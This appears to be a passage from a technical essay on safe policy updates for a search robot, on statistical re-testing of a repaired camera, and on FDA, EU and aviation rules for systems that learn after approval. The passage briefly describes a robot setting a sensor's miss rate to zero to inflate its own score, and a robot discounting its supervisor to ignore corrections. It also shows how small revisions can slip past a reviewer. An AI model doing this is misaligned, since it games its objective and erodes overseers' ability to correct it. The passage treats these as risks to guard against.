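where *V* is the expected total reward in the real task, π is the old policy, ζ is the largest acceptable loss and δ is the acceptable chance of being wrong.

Since the true state is hidden, the program uses the robot's last few readings in its place. It counts how often the robot took each action after each sequence of readings and estimates what tends to follow. If the robot took an action no more than *N* times after a given sequence, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability of taking it there. The program optimises only the other choices.

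The guarantee assumes that a fixed number of recent readings contains everything relevant about the past. It also applies only to the task that produced the data, so data recorded with a working camera cannot be used to determine how to act when the camera fails. The method is therefore more useful for reviewing a mission afterward than for handling an emergency.

The proof also needs a great deal of data. Simão and colleagues show that the guaranteed limit on the loss is

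ζ = [4V_max ÷ (1 − γ)] × √[(2 ÷ N) × ln(2 × |X| × |A| × 2^|Z| ÷ δ)] − G

Here *V*_max is the largest possible total reward or loss, γ is the discount on later rewards and *G* is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. |*X*|, |*A*| and |*Z*| are the numbers of memory states, actions and possible readings. For a tiny task with 18 memory states, two actions and two readings, with γ = 0.9 and δ = 5%, *N* would have to be about 2.8 million to bring the first term down to a tenth of *V*_max. With *N* = 100, the first term is about 17 times *V*_max, so the guarantee allows any possible outcome.

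Simão and colleagues used thresholds between 5 and 100, so their good results are supported more by experiments than by the proof. They tested a maze, the two-door tiger problem and a voicemail system that decides whether to keep a message. For each task, they generated 500 data sets of each size, from one recorded run to 10,000. A method that trusted the estimated model everywhere performed much worse than the old policy in all three tasks, and with little data even its average result was much worse. In the maze, which nearly satisfies the memory assumption, the safe method reliably beat the old policy. Even with a threshold of 5, only the average of the worst 1% of results showed a drop.

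The voicemail task violates the assumption. When the old policy used only the latest reading, the new policy could be significantly worse. Raising the threshold to 50 did not fix this, but letting the new policy remember one more reading did.

Later methods are designed to get more from the same data. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known structure in the model. In the scouting task, for example, one miss rate applies to many buildings, so the robot could pool their results. *SNPL* (2025) describes a method that tests candidate policies against several safety measures at once and returns the old policy if none passes. For the scout, engineers could require that a new policy not increase injuries or unneeded use of gear.

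### How much proof a repaired camera needs

Suppose engineers have cleaned the lens and want 95% confidence that the miss rate is now below 5%. If it were exactly 5%, the chance of detecting *n* gunmen without a miss would be 0.95ⁿ. This must be no more than 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4

The camera therefore has to detect 59 gunmen in a row. In the field, that would take about 197 buildings, or 13 towns. Tests with a dummy weapon, at 20 seconds each, would take about 20 minutes. If engineers allow one miss, they need 93 cases.

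This standard would reject most good cameras. A camera that misses only 1% of gunmen has a 45% chance of failing the test, and the original healthy camera, which misses 5%, would fail 95% of the time. Engineers could instead ask what they need to know for the decision they face:

| What engineers want to show | Detections needed without a miss | Chance that a camera with a 5% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
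| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 5% |
| Miss rate below 16%, the limit for an average loss of 20 seconds per building | 18 | 40% |
| Miss rate below 63%, where the advice changes | 3 | 86% |

Three detections are enough to justify following the camera again in an ordinary street, but not in the street where the advice changes at 3%. The tests must also match the conditions in which the robot will work, because fifty-nine detections in daylight are little evidence of how well the camera works in smoke. If engineers repeat a failed test until the camera passes, they no longer have 95% confidence in the result.

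### Lowering confidence without approval

Since proof is slow, engineers might let the robot lower its confidence in a sensor without approval but require approval to raise it. This would let the robot respond at once to a dead camera, and it would stop the robot from setting a sensor's miss rate to zero to improve its own expected score.

However, a robot can become less cautious when it trusts a sensor less. On a quiet street where 5% of buildings hold gunmen, an alarm means a 50% chance of danger if the camera's false-alarm rate is 5%. If the robot raises its assumed false-alarm rate to 30%, an alarm means only a 14% chance of danger, and the robot stops advising gear. Similarly, a robot that treats its supervisor as a sensor could come to trust the supervisor less and start to ignore corrections. A better rule would allow only revisions that never change the robot's advice from gear to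 no gear, and would bar the robot from revising its estimate of the supervisor's reliability.

Even then, mistaken revisions accumulate if they are permanent and nobody reviews them. If two misses in a row in any mission trigger such a revision, nearly 60% of healthy cameras will be out of use after 100 missions. Each team that has stopped using a healthy camera would then spend 600 seconds per town on gear instead of losing about 230 seconds.

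Extra warnings can also cause injuries if people stop heeding them. Following a healthy camera leads to 1.5 injuries per 100 buildings. If the robot advises gear everywhere and the teammate ignores a share *d* of these warnings at random, there are 30*d* injuries per 100 buildings. A mistaken revision therefore increases injuries once the teammate ignores more than 5% of the warnings. A teammate could easily ignore that many, since the students in the 2018 scouting experiment were often reluctant to wear gear at all.

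The case for caution is much stronger when there is good evidence of a fault. After two independent misses, the camera is 89% likely to be dead, and following it would lead to about 27 injuries per 100 buildings. The revision would do more harm than good only if the teammate ignored more than 90% of the warnings. After three misses in a single dark street, the chance of a fault is 34%, and that threshold falls to 37%. On balance, I would keep the one-way rule for temporary precautions and use a prompt review or a scheduled sensor test to end them.

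### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators face the same choice between reviewing every change and approving some in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan in which the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and their expected effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the application for the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one.

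According to Healthcare Dive, the planned changes should be specific and verifiable, and the manufacturer should state whether it will make them automatically and whether they will differ between clinics. RAPS (2024) reports that a manufacturer must submit any modified plan to the FDA. If a scout came under such rules, engineers could list a range for the miss rate, a counting rule and a test with dummy weapons. It would be hard for them to list the broader revisions proposed in 2018, which could change "any aspect" of its POMDP.

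The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". But changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may require reassessment. A miss rate that moves within a documented range would probably qualify for the exception, while a hidden variable that the robot invents probably would not. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* describes uncertainty about how these rules combine with the separate law on medical devices.

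Few of these duties will bind anyone at the end of 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Article 43, but that article has little practical effect before then because the regulation did postpone the definition of a high-risk system and the requirements that an assessment would check. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will generally come under them only after a significant change in design.

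The same regulation moves machinery, which would include many civilian robots, out of the AI Act's main regime. The European Commission must instead add equivalent safety requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These must reflect a list of AI Act articles on technical requirements, quality management, logs and monitoring, but the list omits Article 43. A robot that counts as machinery might therefore not get the exception for predetermined learning.

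The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, has its own rules on machine learning. Baker McKenzie lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning among the regulation's special categories, and says that six categories of high-risk machinery need assessment by an outside body. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the wait until 2028 and argues that the technical standards available in the meantime cannot replace legal protection. This criticism seems fair for the AI-specific safeguards, although the older machinery rules continue to apply.

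Aviation is moving more slowly towards systems that learn. In November 2025, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular parts of aviation. Wang and colleagues suggested using reinforcement learning to revise a robot's POMDP, so the first proposal does not offer a way to approve such a robot.

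### What a reviewer can miss

A plan approved in advance covers only the changes its writers foresaw, so a reviewer has to judge the rest. Suppose one in ten proposed revisions is harmful. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects a tenth of the good ones reduces the harmful share of approved revisions to 5.8%. A reviewer who cannot tell harmful revisions from good ones leaves that share at 10% and only adds delay.

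Revisions that look trivial can also add up to harm. If the robot proposes five revisions that each cut its assumed miss rate by a tenth, the rate falls from 5% to 2.95%. The fifth takes it below 3%, the threshold at which the robot stops advising gear after a "clear" reading in the most dangerous street. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one sees a change of half a percentage point or less. The reviewer would find the problem by comparing each version with the original model on the cases where their advice differs most.

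Such comparisons are harder if the revision alters thousands of weights in a neural network. *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, treats the opacity of such models as a residual risk that must be managed. The ECA, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, is stricter and considers systems that people cannot understand or track unsuitable for such applications.

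The reviewer has to rely on tests to check an opaque revision. It would take 590 detections without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 5% in each of ten conditions, such as glare, smoke and darkness, and the rate could still be higher in an eleventh. But refusing every opaque revision can also cause harm. If a new network really reduced the camera's miss rate from 5% to 2%, rejecting it would lead to about nine more injuries in every thousand buildings.
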